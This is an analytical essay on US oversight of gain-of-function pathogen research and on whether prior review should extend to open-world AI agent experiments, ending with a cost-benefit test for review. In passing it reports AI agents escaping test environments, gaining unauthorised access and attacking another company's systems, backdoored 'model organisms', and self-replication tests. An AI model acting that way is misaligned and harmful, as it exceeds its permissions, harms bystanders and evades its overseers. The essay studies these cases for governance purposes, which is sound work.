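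Neither change would have helped with research that HHS didn't fund. A company could do the ferret experiment with its own money and never send anyone a proposal. Other rules might still apply, particularly if the virus was on the government's list of especially dangerous agents, but P3CO would not. GAO called oversight of privately funded work limited and repeated an earlier recommendation that a single federal body assess the combined risks of the country's high-containment laboratories, including privately funded research.

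### The defenders' replies

Those who thought P3CO was strict enough could point out that NSABB had advised in 2016 that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. If officials followed that advice, one would expect a short list of referrals.

They could also argue that P3CO was only one of several checks. According to GAO's 2026 report, NIH's peer reviewers also look for biological hazards, its staff use a checklist to identify safety problems, and separate guidelines require institutions to approve the containment of work with altered genes. Rasmussen, a virologist, similarly argues in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026) that institutions and governments already regulate virology at several levels and that its researchers aren't allowed to take catastrophic risks. But many of these checks are about whether a laboratory can handle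 a dangerous pathogen safely. P3CO added a panel outside the funding agency that asked whether anyone should make the pathogen at all.

Defenders can cite the accident record as well. None of the publications GAO reviewed identified an illness or outbreak that had definitively resulted from this kind of research. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed didn't identify one either, but the eighth was convinced that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if the record is clean, a clean record from so few projects is weak evidence of safety. If four projects each had a 1% chance per year of causing an outbreak, there would still be about an 82% chance of no outbreak in five years (0.99²⁰).

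The benefits are no easier to establish. Seven of GAO's eight experts thought the research had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments for particular viruses. A panel weighing benefits against risks therefore has to estimate both with little agreed evidence.

### Two replacements in two years

In December 2022, Congress gave OSTP a year to review the government's policies on this research and establish or update a policy for overseeing it (PolicyRisk, *Title 42, §6627*). OSTP's new policy, released in May 2024, combined P3CO with the rules on "dual use" research, meaning legitimate work whose results someone could use to make weapons. More experiments would need special review than before, though fewer than under a 2023 draft, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for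 risky pathogen studies* (2024).

People on both sides of the dispute liked the policy fairly well. Lipsitch gave it an A minus because it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He objected only that the public would still get no detailed information about the research under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who is wary of restricting useful research, thought the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

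On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for another new policy and told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. Two days later, NIH announced that it would not consider new grants for such work (Reason, 2025). In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), whose wording the University of Maine reproduces, extended the halt to projects already under way. NIH would end its support for dangerous research by foreign organisations in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend all other dangerous research at least until the new policy took effect.

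The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus. The 2025 order instead described outcomes, such as making any infectious agent more harmful or resistant to treatment. Several scientists considered the wording vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while Lipsitch gave the order cautious support.

NIH's suspensions suggest that the scientists had a point. NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, and about half involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* article. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so experts don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous new outbreak. Some of the other paused projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves.

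The government had to write the rules while this research was on hold. It missed deadlines in the order and released the new policy more than 14 months after the order.

### From weighing risks to drawing a line

The U.S. Government policy of July 20, 2026 would bar the government from funding the virologist's ferret proposal if the resulting virus could do serious harm to society. The experiment is meant to make bird flu more transmissible, which is one of seven outcomes in the policy's definition of dangerous research. Under P3CO, a panel could approve such an experiment if the benefits justified the risks, and it did so for two bird flu projects. The new policy has no equivalent step for research that clearly meets the definition.

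The seven outcomes are:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or rebuilding an extinct agent

The P3CO framework used almost the same list to identify which referred proposals needed extra care. In 2026 the list helps decide what the government may fund at all. The older version also made an exception for experiments that weakened immunity if they had a clinical or agricultural justification. The 2026 version omits that exception, although, according to a footnote, officials should weigh the possible benefit of developing medical products against the possible harm.

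The list is broad. A "biological agent" can be any microorganism able to harm a living thing or spoil food, water or materials. Laboratories routinely give bacteria a gene for antibiotic resistance to see which cells have taken up new DNA, and some of these experiments could fit the third outcome. So the policy needs its second test, that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences", to exclude ordinary work.

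The policy defines a "significant" consequence as an event with substantially negative effects on a critical area such as public health, farming, the economy or national security. It gives two useful examples, a surge of patients that stops a health system from working properly and trade losses in an important farm product. But it sets no threshold in deaths or dollars, and replacing "significant" with "substantially" doesn't help a researcher who is unsure. The word "could" makes this harder, because a researcher can imagine a chain of events that leads from almost any pathogen to an overwhelmed health system.

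The policy is clearer about probability than P3CO was. Research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts in the field would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely don't count. This partly addresses GAO's complaint, although one expert could still take "non-trivial" to mean 2% and another 20%.

### Who has to speak up

P3CO depended on the funding agency to notice dangerous proposals. The 2026 policy first requires researchers to decide, before applying for federal money, whether their work is or might be dangerous gain-of-function research, and to confirm the answer in writing. Researchers have at least as much reason as a funding agency to answer "no", so the policy adds several checks.

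Institutions that propose potentially dangerous research must set up an institutional review entity, a committee with at least five members who know enough about the life sciences to judge the work. No member may have a conflict of interest with the research. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents on the committee. A separate institutional official certifies that each application is truthful.

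The funding agency then checks the researcher's answer and looks for anything the institution missed. If the agency still wants to fund a borderline project, the ITPRB receives the researcher and committee's assessment, including any changes that would keep the experiments from becoming dangerous. The ITPRB is a single panel for the whole government, and it has a 90-day target for reviews, which has no equivalent in P3CO. Agency heads can request a faster review if the potential benefits exceed the risks and the research is critical to national security or necessary to respond to a declared emergency. The ITPRB should finish these reviews within 30 days.

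Each year, the ITPRB may also audit up to 25% of the cases in which a researcher answered "no". This is probably the biggest improvement on P3CO, under which the panel never saw a proposal that NIH had not referred. At the maximum rate, a researcher who files one false answer has a one-in-four chance of an audit, and a laboratory that files four has about a 68% chance of at least one (1 − 0.75⁴). But the policy sets no minimum, so the ITPRB could comply without auditing anything. Even at a much lower rate, the workload could be large, because researchers must file an answer with every application for federal life-science money.

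Penalties give researchers a reason to answer honestly. A researcher or institution that gives a false answer can lose current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. New grant agreements must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording refers to the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue people who obtain its money through false statements. The same penalties are harsher when applied to a failure to recognise danger, because someone who honestly misjudges whether their work meets a vague definition could lose five years of funding.

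NIH director Bhattacharya argued in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer judge their own work, 虎嗅网 reports. This is only partly true. The agencies must send borderline proposals to an outside body, which can also check their negative answers. But they establish that body, choose which proposals to consider for funding, and receive a recommendation from the ITPRB instead of a binding decision. A fully independent board outside the funding department would require an act of Congress, as Reason points out. Members of both houses introduced bills for an independent board in March 2025, according to GAO.

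### What the policy leaves out

The policy mostly exempts work done entirely on computers. OSTP is to convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Researchers may use federal money to design a new virus with software, unless the project involves a country or organisation of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the virus. The exemption makes the step from design to physical virus more important, but the policy governs that step only through federal research funding. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) mentions an open letter from the previous month in which signatories including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked lawmakers to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

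Privately funded research remains the largest gap, although the policy narrows it. Any institution that receives federal life-science money must also look for dangerous research that it carries out with other money, and report it to its main federal funder every year. The ban applies only to federal funding, so a university could in principle report such a project and continue it. The policy is only advisory for institutions that receive no federal money. The government "strongly" encourages them to adopt similar procedures and warns that failure to do so may affect their chances of federal funding later, which matters little to a company that never intends to apply. The government acknowledges in the policy's first footnote that stopping all dangerous research would take further legislation.

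### Lists or judgment

The U.S. Government's own summary describes the policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, emphasises that the government has explicitly prohibited dangerous gain-of-function research for the first time and backs the new rules with strong enforcement. An explicit ban has an advantage over case-by-case review because nobody has to estimate the odds of an accident each time, which Fouchier and his critics never agreed on, and no applicant can persuade a panel with an optimistic estimate of the benefits.

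A ban works well only if people can tell what it covers, and most of the criticism is about this. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch, who thought officials could implement the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall went further and thought the government intended to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. In the full article that 虎嗅网 translates, she also pointed out that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it.

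The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) says it supports robust oversight, but ASM (2026) warned that shutting down the policy's broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. He also found the instructions on weighing risks against benefits too broad and possibly confusing.

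The text gives him some grounds for this. The footnote on medical products could mean that a large enough benefit takes an experiment out of the banned category, or only that officials should consider the benefit. The policy's main table allows borderline research after a review, but under the policy's own definition, a "risk mitigation plan" is not a way to allow such research. Agencies will have to decide which reading applies.

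Some practitioners doubt that the new layer is necessary. Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, told Infection Control Today (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, 2026) that existing safeguards already work and asked what gap another committee would fill. GAO's findings show at least one gap, since nobody outside the funding agencies was checking the proposals those agencies chose not to refer.

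A list would be much clearer than a broad definition, because a researcher could look up a virus and get a definite answer. The government already has a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that laboratories must follow special rules to possess or transfer. But a list can be too slow to cover a new threat, and its rules can be too broad for a common one. When the COVID-19 virus appeared, officials told GAO that listing it would hamper the public health response, because hospitals and testing laboratories would face the same inspections and paperwork as research laboratories. HHS can waive those requirements in an emergency, but only for 60 days. In November 2021 it instead listed only certain laboratory-made hybrids of the COVID-19 and SARS viruses. So a list can cover a particular manipulation as well as a pathogen, but only if someone has anticipated it.

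The 2026 policy describes itself as a shift from lists of agents to assessment of risk. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), written for a federation of biology societies, repeats this description. The claim that earlier rules relied on lists fits the old dual-use rules, which applied to specified agents, better than P3CO, which named no pathogens and relied on judgment about their properties. The new policy still uses lists, since it names the seven outcomes and specifically includes the creation of "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

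The tuberculosis projects show that a broad list of outcomes can cover too much research when officials apply it without a firm threshold for harm. P3CO had a firmer threshold, which would probably have excluded most of those projects from review, but NSABB thought it was so high that dangerous work could also escape review. No wording is likely to avoid both mistakes. The government has rewritten the central definition six times in thirteen years, according to Gounder's *Fauci hearing fact-check*.

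If the ITPRB published its reasons for clearing one tuberculosis experiment and rejecting another, researchers could compare their own plans with both. The policy requires the body to report its recommendations publicly every year, leaving out sensitive information. How useful these reports are will depend on whether they include reasons.

### Where things stood in December 2026

The ITPRB was due by October 18, 2026, 90 days after the policy's issue, or by October 26 counting from its public release. Guidance for research institutions was due within 120 days, in the second half of November. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to put the policy's terms into their grants and contracts.

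In early December the review body did not appear to be operating. ASPR said on its page that a federally funded research and development centre (an outside organisation that works for the government under a long-term contract) would run the body to protect its independence. On that page, ASPR did not name the centre or any members, promised details "at a later date", and listed no reviews. NIH does not appear to have published its guidance for institutions either.

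NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that the suspended projects can move forward only once both the guidance and the review body exist. Some of the researchers may have a good case that their work was never dangerous, but about a year and a half after NIH suspended their projects, they still had no independent body to hear it.

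## Does the comparison with pathogen research hold?

The US government has spent more than a decade working out how to oversee dangerous pathogen research. Its experience is a useful guide to AI agents only if the two kinds of experiment are alike in the ways that matter. An argument that they are would go like this:

1. Certain features of pathogen research justify reviewing it before it starts.
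2. Open-world experiments on agent collectives have the same features.
3. So these experiments deserve prior review too.

Nobody appears to have published the argument in exactly this form, although several people have made parts of it. The relevant features come from the dispute over the ferret experiments:

- The work creates a danger that did not exist before.
- The danger can spread by itself.
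- The worst case is a catastrophe.
- Bystanders bear the risk.
- A safer method might answer the question.
- Few groups can do the work, and they depend on a funder.

Some biologists would reject the first premise. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports one biosecurity expert's view that the research is far less dangerous than the viruses evolving in "nature's gigantic lab". The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes a long-running split between virologists who consider the experiments invaluable for pandemic preparation and critics, including other microbiologists. But biologists can doubt that the experiments are very dangerous and still support some review of them. The American Society for Microbiology, for example, criticised the 2026 policy but supports robust oversight.

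The second premise doesn't have to be completely true for the conclusion to follow. Ethics boards review drug trials before they start because of the risk to participants, even though the drugs can't spread from person to person or cause a pandemic. Agent experiments might likewise deserve prior review just to protect bystanders. The absence of those larger risks would still affect how strict the review should be, since a ban or a three-year pause is hard to justify if the worst likely outcome is a few hundred unwanted emails.

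The comparison can also be useful even where agents and pathogens differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews comparisons between AI and nuclear technology and finds that writers use them for several purposes that don't depend on the two being similar. Likewise, someone writing rules for agents can learn from the trouble that the undefined phrase "reasonably anticipated" caused under P3CO.

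### "Gain of function" in AI

The term "gain of function" is loose even in biology. According to *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), about 20,000 papers in PubMed use it in their title or abstract, and a recent review found that only 15 of them describe experiments that meet the US criteria for the dangerous kind.

In AI, the term usually refers to deliberately making a system more harmful to study it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that such research on future systems might uncover capabilities much worse than anyone expected, and calls it prudent only with strict safety procedures, oversight and responsible sharing of results. That recommendation is close to the argument's conclusion, but it concerns training a dangerous model, whereas many open-world experiments use ordinary agents.

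Researchers who build such systems tend to prefer a different biological comparison. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the systems "model organisms" and likens them to laboratory mice with induced diseases. One example is a model with a hidden "backdoor" that makes it behave harmfully when given a particular trigger. The mouse comparison makes the work sound much safer, because a tumour in a mouse can't cause an epidemic. Which comparison is better depends on what the system could do if it escaped containment.

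*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal by researchers at Anthropic, acknowledged that this research means building models more dangerous than would otherwise exist. It argued that the models of the time were too weak to do serious harm, as the best of them failed a test of whether they could copy themselves and keep running without help. The researchers would also only adjust existing models, and would not release the results. The argument that models were too weak was reasonable in 2023, but it no longer holds for the strongest models, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

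An earlier argument was about a test that involved real bystanders. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether the model could acquire money and copy itself to new servers. For phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords, ARC used its own staff or people who had agreed to be targets. But workers on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, dealt with the model without knowing about the test. An ARC employee relayed the messages and would have taken over if any of them had seemed likely to upset a worker.

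In the online discussion that followed, one critic compared the test to spraying a new strain of Ebola around an airport to see whether it would start a pandemic. A defender replied that thousands of people had already been using GPT-4 with less supervision, so ARC's test was more like moving a virus from a market into a high-security laboratory. Someone from ARC agreed that "gain-of-function-like research" needed care, but thought releasing the model was much riskier than testing it.

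Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) give the most detailed scholarly treatment in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. They propose applying the rules for dual-use biology to language models, and write a digital version of each of the seven categories of experiment that NSABB identified in 2007. Some categories translate well, such as weakening a population's immunity, which becomes outpacing the tools that detect fake content, but others don't. In biology, a change in "host range" means that a virus can infect different species, but the digital version is that cheap models let more people misuse them. This describes who can cause the harm rather than whom it can reach. For agents, a closer equivalent would be a message that first works only on agents running one model and then also on agents running another.

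Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on powerful language models in general belongs in the dual-use category, though they don't want to prohibit it. A category that broad would not help a reviewer decide which experiments to examine.

The comparison reached newspapers and blogs in 2026. In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, describes the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as AI's version of "lab leaks". But he calls the government's response to pathogen research an "extreme approach" and doesn't want it repeated for AI. He wants companies to be required to report incidents, and he wants the government to eventually set speed limits and install "brakes" on AI development. Borelli accepts much of the comparison, but the reports he wants would come after the harm,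 and he doesn't ask for prior review of experiments.

Rasmussen uses the comparison to defend virologists. Her satire retells the AI incidents as virus leaks, while an imaginary member of the public keeps asking why nobody outside the laboratories is in charge. She has a point about the double standard, since virologists would not get away with such leaks. But the retelling also makes the incidents sound contagious, and whether they are is part of the dispute.

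Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, also sees a similarity between AI companies' warnings and the gain-of-function dispute, but mostly discusses people who might use AI to design viruses. That is still pathogen research, so the discussion has little bearing on experiments that release agents among strangers.

One can also argue for precautions without mentioning viruses. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) compares incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's agents found their own way out of a test environment, while in the other cases a faulty set-up reportedly left a route open. Google's Gemini reportedly stopped after it had gained unauthorised access, whereas Anthropic described cases in which its models failed to recognise or respect that they had reached real systems. The paper concludes that testing a capable agent can itself be a high-risk activity,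 and calls for anticipating the risks before each run. It adds that its own framework should be revised or dropped if it fails to reduce unauthorised actions or makes the tests useless.

### Does the experiment add a new danger?

The ferret-adapted strains of H5N1 did not exist until researchers made them, so any pandemic they caused would have resulted from the experiments. AI agents, by contrast, already interact in large numbers. More than 27,000 posted on Moltbook in its first days without any researcher's involvement. An experiment with six more may seem to add almost no danger.

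Virologists make a similar argument when they point out that viruses also mutate in nature, but the argument is stronger for agents. Companies already sell agents that can write to strangers, whereas no natural H5N1 strain was known to spread through the air between mammals.

The argument depends on the experiment using ordinary agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent built on a public model has a one-in-a-million chance per day of damaging a stranger's files. If a million of them are already running, we should expect about one accident a day, and an experiment with ten more would add about one accident every 270 years. If the experimenters turn off the safety filters and this raises the daily chance to one in a hundred, the same ten agents would add about one accident every ten days.

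The closest equivalent to gain-of-function research is an experiment that adds a danger not present in the ordinary use of agents. The danger came from an unreleased model in OpenAI's July test, from missing safety filters in the UK AI Security Institute's test, and from messages bred to spread in *Mind Viruses*. P3CO made a similar distinction by covering enhanced pathogens but not natural ones. For agents, what counts as ordinary use would keep changing, because an unreleased model may be on sale six months later.

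Many open-world experiments would fall on the ordinary side of that line. AI Village, for example, sent its emails with public models and ordinary email accounts. Other people's agents also send unwanted email, so the project added little to the total, but that doesn't make its emails less annoying to the recipients or the project less responsible for them.

### Spread and the off switch

Harmful messages can spread among agents much as flu spreads among people, and a reproduction number can describe both. Zenity Labs points out that agents on a shared site such as Moltbook continuously read what others have written. But people can't catch a harmful message from an agent as they catch flu, and agents are easier to protect than people. In *Mind Viruses*, a short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune to the messages, while developing and distributing a vaccine against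 a new flu strain takes months.

Most agents also depend on a model provider's servers, and the provider can cut them off. Moltbook did something similar when it cancelled every agent's key after the security breach. Nobody can cut off a virus this way, which is probably the best reason to review agent experiments less strictly than pathogen research.

However, an off switch, like Fouchier's quarantine, is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the attack lasted six days and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, yet OpenAI took about a week to learn of it. Afterwards, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents'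 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Events can also move too fast for even an attentive owner to step in. Zhang and colleagues found a median response time of 16 seconds on Moltbook.

Agents that run on open-weight models, which anyone can download, are more like viruses because no provider can cut them off and the people who released the model can't recall the copies. They still can't multiply as freely as a virus, since every running copy needs a suitable computer and a capable model needs an expensive one. An experimenter who uses downloaded models can switch off the experiment's own machines, but not copies that have reached someone else's. So a plan that relies on switching the agents off should list the machines they could reach.

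### How bad could it get?

People who estimated the danger of the ferret experiments could look up how many people earlier flu pandemics had infected. They disagreed far more about how likely an escape was than about whether a pandemic could kill millions. Agents have caused no past catastrophe that researchers could use in the same way, and researchers disagree about both the probability and the size of the harm.

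A supporter of review could answer that the US government began reviewing pathogen research before there were agreed estimates of the risk. This shows that a government can act under great uncertainty, but not that every imaginable catastrophe deserves the same treatment. A flu pandemic is a much better understood danger than agents secretly taking over an AI company.

The fear of catastrophe therefore supports review mainly for experiments on the most powerful agents. AI companies usually test these agents in environments they believe to be closed, so a rule that covered only experiments designed to be open-world would miss the experiments most like dangerous pathogen research.

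*Model Organisms of Misalignment* recommends studying each dangerous behaviour in the earliest and smallest models that can show it. This precaution doesn't require an estimate of the odds of a catastrophe. A virologist whose question is about H5N1 itself has less choice of what to study, although some studies can use a weakened strain.

### Bystanders and safer methods

Open-world experiments expose bystanders more directly than pathogen research does. A virologist tries to keep the virus inside the laboratory and endangers outsiders only if something goes wrong, whereas researchers running an open-world experiment deliberately put agents among outsiders. When AI Village asked its agents to perform acts of kindness and get confirmation that people had appreciated them, the agents were almost certain to contact somebody outside the project.

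Companies contact strangers and test new products on customers all the time without asking a safety board. That is a good reason to make the review quick for an experiment that can do little more than send a few emails. But it doesn't justify skipping the review if the agents can also publish accusations or change other people's code, since even a small experiment can then do a lot of harm to one person.

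Safer methods are also easier to find for experiments on agents than for experiments on pathogens. Researchers needed a live virus to show that H5N1 could become transmissible through the air between mammals. An experimenter who wants to know whether agents will send phishing emails can test them on people who have agreed to receive the emails, as ARC did.

Contained experiments take extra work, such as copying the parts of the internet that the agents need. In *Agent Meltdowns*, which used the real internet, agents frequently "melted down", sometimes with real-world consequences, even though the tasks were harmless and nobody was attacking the agents. A simpler container with a live internet connection may therefore be a poor substitute.

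A contained experiment may also be less realistic, but realism doesn't always require involving outsiders. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* describes a scale of realism for studies of harmful behaviour. At the bottom, researchers show only that a model can behave badly if they train or instruct it to. Further up, the behaviour appears under special conditions, then under normal training, and finally even when the training was meant to prevent it. Researchers can move up this scale without contacting outsiders, because it concerns where the behaviour comes from. They need outsiders only to study how outsiders or their agents will react.

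### Who can run an experiment, and what would go on a list?

The comparison fails most clearly on who does the work. The 2014 pause covered 21 projects whose researchers needed specialised laboratories and government money. About 17,000 people registered agents on Moltbook, and a single anonymous person set up the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) notes that genetic engineering is much cheaper than atomic energy, more widely available and easier to misuse. Agent experiments continue that trend. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, counts their low cost and easy scaling among their main advantages. Grinbaum and Adomaitis consider it a serious problem for their own proposal that dual-use rules rely on the government's power over research it funds, while private companies fund most language model development. They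 also warn that rules in one country might not prevent misuse elsewhere.

Fewer groups can run the experiments with the greatest potential for catastrophe, since only a few companies have the strongest unreleased models. Those companies are easier to find, but they don't need grants, so threatening to withhold one wouldn't influence them.

Dangerous agent collectives are also harder to identify in advance than dangerous pathogens. A government can put the 1918 flu virus on a list, and laboratories will know what the listing covers. The danger of an agent collective depends on the combination of models, tools, instructions and number of agents. Campbell (2026), in *Moltbook, Agent Collectives, and the AI Risk Matrix*, argues that interacting agents can behave in ways nobody can attribute to a single model or prompt.

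The combinations quickly become too numerous to list. Five models, eight tools that can each be on or off, and four group sizes already give 5,120 set-ups (5 × 2⁸ × 4), without counting mixed groups or different instructions. Experimenters also don't always stick to one set-up. Vaccaro is concerned that they can easily change the model, the wording or the settings after seeing early results, which makes the findings unreliable. It also means that a reviewer might approve one collective and the experimenters run another. The shared-memory experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues showed that half a sentence of instructions can decide whether separate agents become a collective.

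Biologists have a version of this problem too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that a hazard can be spread across several short pieces of DNA, and recommends that companies selling DNA consider what a sequence does and which orders are related, instead of relying only on its similarity to known sequences. A reviewer of agent experiments could similarly consider what the whole group can do. In an online discussion of whether AI has an equivalent of gain-of-function research, one participant suggested starting with functions that would be dangerous for a model to have, such as finding unknown security holes. The 2026 US pathogen policy takes much the same approach with its seven outcomes, so the lack of a simple list is not a decisive difference.

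### Field trials and a balloon

Open-world experimenters release their agents, whereas pathogen researchers try to contain viruses. Research that also involves release, such as a field trial of a genetically modified crop, may therefore be a better comparison.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* compares AI with the early days of genetic engineering. The scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 called for a voluntary moratorium on certain genetic experiments, but also offered safety guidelines and recommended that the research continue. They were mainly concerned with laboratories. Rules for releasing organisms outdoors came later. The European Union's Directive 2001/18, for example, requires permission before anyone deliberately releases a modified organism, with separate procedures for experiments and products. Applicants must assess the organism together with the environment that will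 receive it. The directive also follows a "step by step" principle, under which researchers reduce containment and increase the scale only if the earlier steps show it is safe to continue.

Crop trials resemble open-world agent experiments in several ways. The release is deliberate, neighbours may not have agreed to it, the organism may spread, and the risk depends on where it goes. Having a procedure for products as well as experiments also stops a company from avoiding review by calling its experiment a service. But a crop trial has a known location, so officials can tell the neighbours beforehand, whereas an agent may choose whom to email only after the experiment has started. Crops also grow slowly enough for inspectors to keep up with them.

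The other comparison is with SCoPEx, a Harvard project to study whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The researchers planned to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon, far too little to affect the climate. In 2021, they wanted to test the balloon in Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, and environmental groups objected, and the project's own advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had consulted the public. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

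Opponents objected mainly to scientists taking a first step towards altering the climate without asking the people it might affect, rather than to the dust itself. SCoPEx is therefore a useful comparison for complaints that a calculation of physical harm leaves out, such as Willison's objection to sending strangers messages that no human had reviewed. It also resembles agent experiments in that the researchers set up an advisory committee without a law designed for such trials. It is a poor guide to the risks themselves, because scientists could predict the effects of two kilograms of dust much better than anyone can predict what ten agents will do.

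| Feature | Pathogen research | Modified crop trial | SCoPEx | Open-world agent experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | No | Yes | Planned | Yes |
| Can spread afterwards | Yes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| Plausible worst case | Pandemic | Mostly ecological or farm damage | Negligible from the trial itself | Mostly limited; disputed for the strongest models |
| Easy to stop | Not after an escape | Not if seeds or pollen spread | Yes | Often, if someone notices |
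| Also done as a business | Rarely | Yes | Not by this project | Yes |
| Outsiders known in advance | No | Mostly | Partly | Often not |

Crop trials are the best comparison for most open-world agent experiments, but pathogen research is a better one for tests of powerful agents that are supposed to stay contained. A step-by-step rule might start agents on fake inboxes, then let them interact with people who have agreed to take part, and then let them send a few messages to strangers. Experimenters would have to show what happened at each step before moving to the next, and they would have to return to fake inboxes whenever they introduced a new model or tool.

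## When review before release is worth its cost

It takes time to test every new model on fake inboxes before real ones, and to wait for a panel to read the plan. Whether review is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents and how much useful research it delays or blocks. It helps to put numbers on both, even if some are guesses.

### What a result is worth

Information value is the expected gain from making a decision with an experiment's result instead of without it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the idea to decision theorists of the 1950s and 1960s. It describes one practical measure, which is the most a decision-maker should pay to learn the result before choosing.

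Suppose a company runs AI assistants for thousands of customers and is considering letting the assistants message one another. In this invented example, there is a 70% chance that the feature will work well and earn $10 million, and a 30% chance that false claims will spread among the assistants and cost $20 million. Without an experiment, the company would launch the feature, because its expected gain is 0.7 × $10 million − 0.3 × $20 million = $1 million. If an experiment could reveal for certain whether the feature works, the company would launch only in the good case, and its expected gain would be 0.7 × $10 million = $7 million. The experiment's information value is the difference, $6 million.

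Real experiments sometimes miss problems. If an open-world experiment detects the problem 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, its value falls to $4.8 million. A contained experiment that detects the problem half the time is worth $3 million. The open-world version therefore adds only $1.8 million, which is the amount to weigh against the risk to bystanders, because the company can get the other $3 million without involving them.

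Review before release has no value if the company will launch whatever the result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about tests of agents already in use, which have value only if somebody makes a repair because of the findings. In the deployment it studied, findings arrived every two weeks, but the company updated the live system only three times in five months. The company may have bundled many repairs into each update, but if it couldn't keep up with the repairs, more testing would have added little.

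An unreliable result is also worth less. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show "anchoring", the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, depending on the model, wording and other settings. A researcher who reported only one version could have supported almost any conclusion, and a company that relied on that version could easily have made the wrong choice.

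### A test for review

Nobody appears to have published a test for when an agent experiment deserves review, but ordinary cost-benefit reasoning suggests one. Review pays when

**r × p × H > c + (f + d) × V**

where:

- p is the chance that the experiment causes serious harm
- H is the size of that harm in dollars
- r is the share of the expected harm that review prevents
- c is the cost of the review itself
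- V is the experiment's information value
- f is the chance that reviewers block a good experiment
- d is the share of the information value lost to delay

Without review, the experiment is worth V − p × H on average. Review reduces the expected harm to (1 − r) × p × H, but it also reduces the information value to (1 − f − d) × V and costs c. Review passes the test if the expected harm it prevents is larger than those two losses combined. Adding f and d slightly overstates the losses, because an experiment that never runs can't also run late.

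Here are three invented cases:

| | Small supervised study | Internet-wide release | Same release, lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious harm (p) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Size of harm (H) | $1 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Share prevented (r) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Harm prevented** | **$500** | **$2.5 million** | **$25,000** |
| Cost of review (c) | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
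| Lost information, (f + d) × V | Any loss adds to the cost | 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million | $1 million |
| **Total cost** | **At least $20,000** | **$1.02 million** | **$1.02 million** |
| Does review pay? | No | Yes | No |

A review of the small study would have to cost less than $500 to pay for itself. That might buy a few hours of a colleague's time, but not a review panel.

Without review, the riskier release has an expected harm of $5 million, which equals the value of the information, so the experiment is worth nothing on average. Review makes it worth about $1.5 million. But if the chance of harm is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the same review wastes about $1 million, nearly all of it through delays and mistaken refusals rather than the panel's fees.

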